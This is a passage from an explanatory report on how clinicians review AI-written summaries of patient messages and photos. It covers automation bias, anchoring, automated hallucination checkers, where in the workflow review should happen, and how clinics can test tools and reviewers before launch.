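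After adjustment, the errors lowered the diagnostic score by an average of 14 percentage points across all six cases. If they affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The training may have prevented a larger loss, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

But a shared mistake does not always mean that the doctor followed the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish mistakes doctors took from the AI from those they made independently. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some.

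When the AI was wrong and the physician could see its suggestion, the physician's leading diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the suggestion was hidden, the diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and software. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the AI's influence, but it could be due to chance. In experiments without such a comparison, including Biro's, doctors would probably have made some of the errors attributed to automation bias anyway.

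Reliance can also grow with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists using an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the tool was right, or become less critical. Biro and colleagues suspect that reliable tools make people less watchful because most of the drafts reviewers see are fine. If so, reviewers could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as a tool improves.

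#### Time pressure

Giving reviewers more time is unlikely to be enough to prevent missed errors. The radiologists in Spitzer's trial had no time limit, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, yet both groups followed wrong advice. Biro and colleagues suggest that fatigue and workload contributed to the missed errors in their study, but they did not vary the workload to test this.

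#### Anchoring

Anchoring means starting from an answer someone has supplied and adjusting it too little. It can happen even if the reviewer does not know that a machine wrote the draft. In an older GPT-4 study at Mass General Brigham, six cancer doctors first wrote their own replies to invented patient questions, then edited AI drafts for the same kind of question without being told who had written them. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

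Doctors may have kept the AI's educational passages because they liked them, which would be harmless. Omissions from the drafts matter more. If left unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have put a patient at risk, most often because they did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI. A warning that AI wrote the summary is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

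However, one trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found little sign that doctors copied the assessments of a chatbot that interviewed patients before the consultation. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. But the doctors with the chatbot's help also saw the patients themselves, which gave them plenty of other information. A doctor working through an inbox has less information to check the summary against.

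#### Not seeing the source

Some false statements are impossible to recognize without the source. In Shemtob and colleagues' comparison of record summaries, according to one AI summary, a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. The full record showed that the doctor raised it because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the relevant blood test had not yet been done. The false explanation was medically reasonable, so a doctor reading only the summary would have had no reason to question it.

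People defer more to an output when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The sore-throat patient's doctor will probably accept "swollen tonsils" more readily if the photo is three clicks away than if it appears beside the text.

### What checking and editing cost

Whether AI drafts save time is still uncertain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and almost always edited them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

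Access logs from a large New York health system show the same mixture. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) follows 75 professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies went out 6.76% faster but required slightly more steps on screen. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read. The published figures cover use and speed, but not whether anyone caught errors.

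Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing work in more detail. Their team at Dartmouth collected 146,000 exchanges from patient portals, but used 144,000 of them to train models. The tests used sets of 100 to 300 messages. For each message, another AI model compared the draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and produced two numbers:

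- **Precision** is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to delete the rest.
- **Recall** is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The clinician would have to add the rest.

In one test, three small open models without special training averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26, so a clinician who wanted exactly her own reply would delete 93% of the draft and still have to write 74% of the reply. Real editing is lighter because a clinician can accept a good reply that she would have worded differently. Larger models might also do better.

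In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, estimates that drafts help substantially only when the physician changes less than 30% of the text. His colleagues say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on short messages. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

One of Dartmouth's examples shows that reviewers need to notice what a draft omits as well as correct what it says. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the AI suggested telling her that the medication might require a change of diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that nothing in the draft would have prompted.

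Fully checking a summary of a short message means reading the message, which the doctor could have done without the tool. Summaries are more likely to save time when the record is long, or when something directs the reviewer to the few statements that need attention. For comparison, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted consultation note.

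### Looking at the photo before reading the summary

A reviewer who looks at the photo first can form her own view before the summary's "swollen tonsils" influences her. The software could show the photo alone and reveal the summary only after she has typed a few words about what she sees. If she has typed "throat looks normal", the conflict with the summary is hard to overlook.

The closest trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), had 70 physicians diagnose written cases without images and assigned them to see a GPT-4 assistant's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

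That result is weak evidence against looking at the photo first. The AI scored 87% by itself, so any arrangement that led doctors to follow it would do well. Nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against a wrong answer. That protection matters more for photo findings, because current models still misread many clear photos.

Reviewers should wait until the tool has finished its summary before entering their own opinion. Otherwise the tool may adopt a reviewer's mistake, and its agreement will look like confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines eight AI models and describes how a doctor's stated diagnosis can change what a model recommends, for better or worse. Everett and colleagues also saw signs of this, even though they had instructed the assistant to analyze each case independently first.

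### Putting the source on the screen

A reviewer can't correct a mistaken "swollen tonsils" without seeing the tonsils, and showing the photo beside the summary lets them compare the two without having to open it. The results with mammograms and scans show that seeing the image doesn't always protect readers from wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's text without the image, so they don't measure how much the image helped.

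For text, links from each summary sentence to the patient's own words do the same, and a sentence with no link deserves suspicion. Links can't reveal omissions, so the software also has to mark the parts of the patient's message that the summary does not cover.

### Uncertainty flags and refusals

An uncertainty flag is useful if it marks doubtful findings and not clear ones. In Dolphin and Knowles's tests on skin photos, the models' self-reported confidence was high almost every time, so it did not provide such a flag.

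Listing alternatives is another way to express doubt, but it may backfire. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists repeated a wrong leading diagnosis most often when they were given ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete list, so readers stop searching for others. Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because a reader can find the faulty step. That advantage is uncertain because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

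A tool can avoid some errors by declining to interpret a blurred, missing or unsuitable image. If it writes "photo too dark to assess", the reviewer has no false finding to catch and knows to look for herself or request another picture. The clinic has to watch for images the tool should have refused and usable ones it rejected. Readers in the mammography and CT experiments always received a suggested answer, so those experiments can't show how reviewers respond to a refusal.

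### Automated checkers

An automated checker compares the summary with its source and marks the places that need attention. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a checker for text. It puts red flags on summary sentences that seem unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

For the red flags, an AI model rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The checker flags a sentence if its average is at or below a threshold λ. A higher threshold catches more hallucinations but gives the reviewer more to check. To choose it, the team used *n* sample documents with known errors and took the lowest λ that satisfied

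*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

*R*(λ) is the share of sample documents that contain at least one unflagged hallucination, and α is the risk that the clinic accepts. With 100 sample documents and an α of 15%, *R*(λ) can be at most 14.15%, so no more than 14 documents may contain an unflagged hallucination.

This limit holds on average if new documents resemble the samples. It also depends on the error labels, most of which came from GPT-5. In a separate check on 46 clinician-labeled documents, the red flags covered 88% of the hallucinated sentences.

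Checking for omissions takes the reviewer more work. At the same risk setting, the checker marked 29% of the source sentences in transcribed consultations and 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents. If the rate for patient messages is similar to that for consultations, the checker might mark about six sentences in a 20-sentence message. In a long hospital record, the doctor would still have to read most of the text because it would be flagged in blue.

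Three clinicians on the team carried out 75 reviews to see whether the flags helped. Without the flags, they identified 50.4% of the omissions. With them, coverage rose to 79%, and the reviews took no longer. The 79% appears to include omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians did not identify, because the clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%. The result is promising, but an independent trial is still needed because there were only three reviewers and they had helped to develop the method.

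Bedi and colleagues tested the checker only on text. It could confirm that "hives after penicillin" comes from the patient's message, but checking "swollen tonsils" would require a second model that can read the photo, and that model might also misread it.

Flags can also cause automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites older research in which faulty computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. A reviewer who trusts the flags may miss false sentences that have no flag. A clinic that uses a checker should still have reviewers look directly at allergies, urgent symptoms and anything taken from a photo.

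### A second reader or a specialist

A second reader helps most if she checks the summary without knowing what the first reader decided. Otherwise, she can anchor on the first reader's approval as well as on the AI's summary. Radiology departments already have two people read some reports, and *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes this as slow, expensive and imperfect, with experienced radiologists missing up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors. Reviewers of patient summaries may miss a much larger share. If two reviewers each caught a third of the errors independently, together they would still miss more than 40%.

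A clinic that can't have two readers review every summary might use a second reader only for photos that the first finds hard to judge. The second reader should be familiar with that kind of image.

Clinicians with more expertise in the type of image catch more errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time, so a specialist's approval doesn't guarantee that the finding is correct.

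The physicians in Pakistan had learned how language models fail, which is a different skill from interpreting photos. Someone with that knowledge may still be unable to tell an abscess from ordinary swelling, so the person who checks a photo finding should first be able to interpret the photo unaided.

### When review makes a correct output worse

If AI becomes better than the doctors who check it, their corrections could do harm. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 supports this concern to some extent. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

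The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and that none took part. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the study was a simulation without patient outcomes, and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital. But the lead on emergency cases is also large, so the choice of unusual diseases can't fully explain it.

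The study compares AI with doctors working alone and doesn't measure what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer. Other trials are more informative on that question. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model while others used conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians who had access to the model apparently made little use of its good advice.

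Later trials found more benefit. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both groups with AI scored clearly higher than the 75% that physicians reached with conventional resources, though neither scored higher than the AI alone. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it.

When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right, the radiologists in Spitzer's trial still gave a different one 6% to 25% of the time, depending on the format and the quality of its explanation. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, so putting its text straight into reports would have produced more correct diagnoses on those 20 cases.

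Goldsmith-Pinkham's data suggest that something similar happens in practice. When radiologists diagnosed a lung clot that the AI had not reported, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. Some clots may have dissolved with treatment between scans, so the first diagnoses were not necessarily wrong.

Where AI and clinicians perform about equally, rewriting every AI report would take a lot of work for a small improvement. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of those by radiologists.

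Most of this evidence is about diagnosis, but a summary has to be faithful to its source. A doctor can see that a summary omits a reaction to penicillin without being better at diagnosis than the AI. Diagnostic cases are also usually tidy accounts from a clinician, or from a simulated patient who answers every question, whereas a real patient's message may be vague or incomplete. The reviewer can phone the patient to find out more.

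The worry is more serious for photos, where the reviewer's reading and the tool's may both be guesses. Suppose the tool reports a possible abscess behind the tonsil and the family doctor can't see one. If she deletes it from the summary, she may remove a correct finding that would have sent the patient to hospital. She should be free to correct any statement that the patient's message contradicts, but when her reading of a photo differs from the tool's on a potentially serious finding, it is safer to keep both readings in the record and examine the patient.

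## Choosing where in the workflow the professional reviews

A professional should review the summary alongside the patient's photo before anyone acts on it in a way that is hard to undo. At that stage, a doctor can compare the summary with the photo and correct a false sentence before it does harm. A later correction can't undo a two-day wait or a dose of the wrong drug that the sentence has already caused.

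The first use of a summary that is hard to undo differs between clinics. It may be a prescription, or a ranking that software made before any clinician opened the message. A professional could review the summary at any of six points between the arrival of the photo and an audit weeks later, or the service could do without review.

### When the photo arrives

A nurse who reviews the patient's photo and message before the tool runs hasn't seen a summary, so the tool can't influence her. She can prevent errors caused by unsuitable input, such as a photo too dark to judge or a complaint outside the tool's range. If she sees what could be an abscess, she can phone the patient at once. She can't catch errors the tool makes afterwards, such as leaving the patient's reaction to penicillin out of the summary.

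Someone has to look at every photo, including the trivial ones. At a guessed 20 seconds each, 1,000 photos take about five and a half hours.

Hospital dermatology already works this way without AI. Jiang and colleagues describe how other clinicians send photos with a short note to dermatologists, who use them to decide which patients need to be seen in person. An app that rejects blurred photos can't replace the dermatologist's review, because a sharp photo can show an emergency.

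### Before the summary sets a place in the queue

Suppose the woman with the sore throat writes on Friday evening and mentions near the end of her message that she can't swallow her own saliva. The tool writes: "Sore throat for five days, mildly swollen tonsils. Asks about antibiotics." Based on this summary, software puts her in the routine queue. On Monday a doctor opens the message, compares the summary with the photo, notices a bulge beside one tonsil and corrects the text.

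The clinic would record this as a success, since the reviewer caught the error. But the patient spent the weekend at home with a condition that can close the airway. This case is easy to miss because the harm is a delay that happens before any clinician has looked.

In this workflow, ranking is the first use of the summary that is hard to undo, so the review has to come before it. The reviewer needs the message, the photo and the proposed rank. She also has to be on duty when messages arrive, which makes this one of the more expensive review points.

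Jiang and colleagues tested how well five models recognize severe skin conditions in their hospital cases. An AI judge classified the models' answers and the dermatologists' diagnoses as severe or not, and dermatologists checked some of its decisions. From the photos alone, every model identified fewer than half of the severe cases. MedGemma-4B identified 45.6% and GPT-4.1 36.4%. With the referring clinician's note, both identified about 55% to 65%.

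Those models are old, and newer ones may do better. But sensitivity generally fell when the team excluded cases in which the note already suggested a diagnosis, and a patient's own message seldom includes a clinician's suspicion. The test also used past cases rather than a live queue.

If 20 of 1,000 patients need care the same day and the tool recognizes 60% of them, 12 move to the front of the queue and 8 wait with the routine requests.

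The tool helps the 12, since without any ranking all 20 would wait their turn. But the other eight now wait behind every message the tool moved ahead of them, so they may be worse off than in a plain queue.

A limit on waiting time reduces this harm. If a nurse looks at every photo within two hours whatever its rank, a wrong rank delays that review by two hours at most. That delay is probably acceptable for a rash but not for a throat that is swelling shut, so the clinic would still need to tell patients with trouble breathing or swallowing to call for help instead of writing.

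### Before a clinician relies on it

When review takes place after the queue and before the treatment decision, the reviewer is usually the doctor who will answer the patient. If the software shows her the message, photo and summary together, she can correct most errors that the sources reveal, but she can't undo any delay in the queue. The review adds little work when the message is short. Hospitals that use Epic's drafted replies rely on review at this stage.

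The weakness of review before the visit is that a busy doctor can skip it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent care appointments described their problem to the chatbot up to five days beforehand. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians reported having had no chance to review the transcript or summary before the visit.

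A doctor who reads the summary but skips the transcript runs a greater risk than one who reads neither, because they may rely on a false summary. The survey asked about the two together, so it can't show how often doctors read only the summary.

The study had two other safeguards. Before the AI was involved, clinic staff had established that none of the patients needed emergency care. A physician also watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to make sure that a patient's symptoms were not an emergency. Live supervision lets a physician correct an error within moments, but it requires the physician's full attention for each patient, so few services could provide it outside a trial.

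### Before it enters the record

A clinician who reviews the summary before saving it can compare it with the photo and with what she learned from the patient. If it wrongly reports "swollen tonsils", she can remove the phrase before a colleague mistakes it for an examination finding. Epic's tools for drafting visit notes work this way, and the main drawback is the time spent editing the note.

Staff can amend a summary after it enters the record, but by then an error may already have been copied into a referral letter. Saving the photo with the entry lets the next reader check the summary against it. If the software saves its summary as soon as the patient's message arrives, it should mark the text as unreviewed until someone signs it.

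In most clinics, reviewing the summary when the doctor completes the note can't be the only check, because she has usually decided on treatment by then.

### Before anything reaches the patient

In a clinic that answers messages in order of arrival, the reply may be the first use of the summary that is hard to undo, because the patient can act on it within minutes. A professional who reviews the drafted reply before it is sent, alongside the message, photo and summary, can stop wrong advice, but she may not notice that the tool never asked an important question.

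*AMIE with guardrails*, a version that Google tested in 2025, separates taking the history from giving advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes how it works:

1. The chatbot interviews the patient. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice.
2. The chatbot summarizes what it has understood and asks the patient to correct it.
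3. The system writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits both texts if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The second step is worth copying because the patient can spot some errors, such as a son's fever attributed to his mother, more easily than any doctor can.

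Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For every case, the chatbot, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient, with instructions not to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

The reviewers accepted the chatbot's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. They accepted 80% of the messages by the early-career physicians. The leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the chatbot's cases, compared with 53.3% for those physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a complete text consultation, although the consultations used for comparison came from an earlier study.

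The physicians' review was less successful. Their edits did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of the chatbot's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent raters judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. But reviewers consistently corrected details the chatbot had invented. Having the transcript beside the note probably helped, since they could check doubtful details without leaving the screen.

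Reviewers could not recover information that the interview had missed. The chatbot covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the case writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups, and a good clinician would not ask about every sign on such a list. Still, a reviewer who reads only the transcript has to notice which questions were not asked.

Google funded the study and employed its authors. The clinicians had no training in withholding advice, which is an unusual task for a physician, so the researchers think the results underestimate them. The consultations involved no photos. A clinic that adapted the design to include them would have to put each photo next to the transcript, and the review would probably take longer.

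This design withholds advice until a physician is free. The wait did not endanger the actors playing patients, but it puts a real patient with a serious condition at risk. Any service that copies the design needs better ways for reviewers to escalate a case and to contact the patient themselves, both of which reviewers said in interviews that they wanted.

The same paper describes other ways of dividing the work. At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot takes the history, and a licensed clinician reviews the transcript and deals with the patient. With Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. A patient may read a wrong reply before the doctor corrects it, which is one reason to exclude high-risk conversations, as Alan does. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India,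 and nurse-midwives vote on a reply when it can't answer. This arrangement saves the nurse-midwives time, but it depends on the software identifying the questions it can't answer, which the models tested on skin photos did badly.

### Checking a sample afterwards

A reviewer who checks old summaries can see the photo, the message and the summary, and often what happened to the patient, which reviewers earlier in the workflow can't know. She can find out, for example, that the tool keeps missing allergies and have the maker fix it, but she usually can't help the patients whose summaries she is reading.

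Reviewing a sample of summaries takes little reviewer time and suits uses in which a single error does little harm. It also supplements earlier review, because it can reveal what the first reviewers missed.

Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, mention a measure that is even easier to collect, the number of corrections people make to AI-written documents. That number is ambiguous on its own because it can fall when the tool improves or when its users stop reading carefully.

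### An example with 1,000 photo queries a week

A simple formula shows how much the catch rate matters:

errors remaining = queries × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a service receives 1,000 photo queries a week, 10% of its summaries contain an error, and each review takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Catch rate before use | Errors remaining at first use | Reviewers' time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
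| No review | 0 | 100 | None |
| Review of every summary | One third | 67 | About 33 hours |
| Review of every summary | 80% | 20 | About 33 hours |
| 5% sample after use | 0 | 100 | Under 2 hours |

The catch rate of one third comes from the simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians checked AI-drafted text replies. The physicians saw no photos, so the rate for photo summaries could be higher or lower. The 80% figure is a hypothetical target.

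If reviewers catch a third of the errors, each error caught takes about an hour of professional time. If they catch 80%, each takes 25 minutes. Improving the review can also leave fewer errors than improving the tool. For every 100 errors the tool makes now, 20 would remain if reviewers caught 80%. If the maker instead halved the error rate and reviewers still caught a third, 33 would remain.

The 5% sample covers 50 summaries and about five of the 100 errors, and the reviewer sees each summary only after someone has used it. A reviewer who catches a third of those errors would notice one or two. An error that occurs once a week would take 20 weeks on average to appear in the sample.

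The formula gives a spelling mistake and a missed abscess the same weight. It also doesn't account for timing unless the service counts only the errors that reviewers catch before the summary is first used. In a clinic that ranks messages by their summaries, an error corrected after the ranking should count as a miss.

### No professional at all

People who show a chatbot a photo of a rash usually do so without a clinician. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that 32% of US adults told KFF pollsters in March 2026 that they had turned to AI about health in the previous year, a figure that includes questions without pictures. People can also download specialized apps such as Rash ID and Skin Scanner, which Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, selected as among the most popular.

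#### Photos of skin cancer

Xenochristou and colleagues also compared benign growths with cancers in IMCBench, their test of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They rated the safety of the advice in 1,240 simulated conversations on a five-point scale that gives high scores mainly for a firm referral.

Of the conversations about benign growths, 53.8% scored 4 or more, compared with only 28.7% of those about malignant growths. The models described both kinds about equally accurately, so the weakness was in the advice. They often offered a harmless explanation and told the patient to see someone only if the spot did not improve within a week or two. Very low scores were about equally common for both kinds of growth, which suggests that most of the difference came from vague referrals rather than plainly dangerous advice.

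A clinician who saw the photo could replace the advice to seek care "if it doesn't improve" with an appointment. Without a clinician, the patient has to judge whether a spot has improved, and many cancers change too slowly for a patient to tell in two weeks.

Two of the AI systems tested also did the scoring. On 35 conversations, the safety scores they gave were within one point of the clinicians' average in 88.6% of cases, as often as two clinicians were within one point of each other. Newer models have since replaced these.

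#### What people do with the answer

Google tested whether an AI tool helps people understand skin photos. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports that 2,345 US adults made 11,725 evaluations of other people's cases. One group used ordinary web tools, another saw an AI prototype's suggestions, and a third saw dermatologists' suggestions through the same interface.

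The AI made people better at naming the condition but only modestly better at choosing the next step. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* likewise reports "some benefits" for next steps. The next step matters more for safety than the name does. People may also choose differently when they are looking at their own skin.

#### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

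The most widely reported test of 2026 used no photos. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes its researchers' study as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January. The researchers gave the product 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

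That figure is less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it rests on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four lettered answers and forbade it to ask questions. When the researchers gave the four cases to six other leading models with the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the models answered patient-style versions in free text, but every under-triaged answer recommended same-day care instead of immediate care.

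In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the lettered option for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 attempts and recommended emergency care in every free-text answer. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This criticism of the chatbot study is convincing, because people who use chatbots don't make them answer with a letter. The letter format did not always lower scores. On the full set of 60 cases, it scored 84.4% and free text scored 78.7%. But software that ranks a clinic's queue does have to pick a category, and it can't add "unless you are short of breath" and wait for a reply. A clinic should therefore judge a queue tool by the categories it assigns, however sensible its explanations are.

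#### Autonomous tools with official approval

Some medical uses of AI may eventually stop requiring human review. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, also reports on ADVOCATE, a US government program that selected its teams in June 2026. The teams have three years to build an autonomous AI agent for patients with heart disease and obtain FDA authorization. If they succeed, evidence about the whole system would replace a check on each output. The photo tools available to patients today have no comparable evidence.

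### Lighter review for low-risk uses

Thirty-three hours a week is nearly a full-time job, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of harmless summaries may stop paying attention. It therefore makes sense to spend less effort reviewing the summaries in which errors matter less.

Scott and colleagues propose introducing generative AI in five phases, in order of rising risk to patients:

1. documentation and summaries;
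2. operational efficiency;
3. quality and safety improvement;
4. support for clinical decisions;
5. advice to laypeople.

Tools in the first two phases could take a fast pathway to approval, with observational studies or checks after launch. Tools in the last two would need pragmatic clinical trials, which are run under ordinary working conditions. Every tool would also need validation on local data.

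These tiers determine how much evidence a tool needs, not how closely a clinician should check each output. Using them to decide how closely to check would be risky with photos. Summarizing a patient's message looks like a phase 1 task even if the tool also interprets her photo. Phase 2 includes patient triage and automated image interpretation, so a tool that ranks patients by their photos could qualify for the fast pathway. The review focuses on text and covers literature up to August 2024, which may explain why the tiers fit photo tools poorly.

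A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether a photo is low-risk until someone looks at it. "A spot on my back" could be a harmless mole or a melanoma, and the patient is writing because she can't tell. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a test in India of Aysa, a consumer skin app. The app's top three suggestions included the correct condition in 86.1% of cases overall, but its best sensitivity for malignant tumors was 10%. A service that let such an app decide which photos needed a professional would miss most patients with malignant tumors.

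The objection rules out using the photo to decide which summaries need review, but that decision can still depend on how the summary will be used. A summary that only helps staff find an old conversation doesn't need individual review, whatever the photo shows, as long as a clinician looked at the photo when the patient sent it.

Professionals can also review some cases briefly instead of in full. Suppose a nurse spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 photos a week and sends a fifth of the cases for a full two-minute review. That would take about 12 hours a week, compared with 33 if every case had a full review. The time and the proportion are assumptions, and a quick look would catch fewer errors than a full review. The doctor who answers the other 800 patients would still have to read their messages, because the nurse would have checked only the photos.

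### Where the rule needs help

Monday's correction came too late for the woman with the sore throat because her summary had already been used in a way that was hard to undo. Review should come before the first such use, though this rule is harder to apply in some cases.

**Urgent warnings.** Clinicians can approve fixed warnings in advance, such as a message telling a patient to call an ambulance, and let the software send them immediately. Applied literally, the rule would hold each of these messages until a doctor approved it. But waiting is also hard to undo, and an unnecessary trip to the emergency department usually does less harm than a missed emergency. The software should not be able to send reassurance the same way.

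Some photos can't settle the question. A clear picture of the son's throat would mislead even a reviewer who followed the rule, so the reviewer also needs a way to contact the patient.

The harmful edits in the AMIE cases are another reason to let reviewers record their own reading beside a finding they only doubt, instead of changing it. They are a weak reason to drop the review, because a missed emergency can do more harm than a wrong edit.

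To apply the rule, a clinic can find the first row that describes how it uses its summaries. If several rows apply, it needs a review at each corresponding point unless a reviewer has already checked the same text against the photo.

| What the summary does | When a professional should review | What the reviewer needs | If the clinic can't arrange that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients by urgency | Before the ranking takes effect | The photo, the full message and the skill to recognize an emergency in that kind of picture | Keep the order of arrival and have someone look at every photo within a short fixed time |
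| Informs the clinician who will answer | Before she decides on care | The photo and message on the same screen as the summary | Turn off photo interpretation and show her the photo |
| Goes into the medical record | Before anyone saves it as a reviewed entry | The photo, the message and any examination findings | Save the patient's own words and photo, and mark the summary as unreviewed |
| Becomes advice to the patient | Before the software sends it | The photo, the message, the draft and a way to contact the patient | Send only a receipt and warnings that clinicians approved in advance |
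| Helps staff find or file old cases | Afterwards, by sampling | The photo, the message and the outcome if known | Do without the summary |
| Comes from a chatbot the patient used alone | When the patient brings the answer to a clinician | The original photo and the patient herself | Treat the answer as unreviewed |

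## Testing the tool and its reviewers before and after launch

A clinic that adopts an AI summary tool needs to know how often the tool makes serious errors with its own patients, and how often its own reviewers catch them. Published rates come from other patients and other staff. The clinic can measure both by working through eight steps:

1. Write down what the tool is for and which images it must not interpret.
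2. Collect a test set of the clinic's own patient queries and photos.
3. Score the tool's summaries of them.
4. Run the tool silently beside normal care.
5. Test the reviewers with planted errors.
6. Launch in stages.
7. Monitor the tool and the reviewers.
8. Stop if either crosses a limit.

### Intended use and limits

A statement of intended use should be narrow enough that two people would agree whether a photo falls within it. One example is "Summarizes messages from adults, with photos of the skin, eyes or throat, for a doctor who sees the message and photo on the same screen." The statement might exclude children, photographs of X-rays and pictures of more than one person. For an excluded image, the tool should write "photo not interpreted" and a clinician should look at the image.

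The clinic should set its limits at the same time, because people who have spent months installing a tool are tempted to explain away a bad result.

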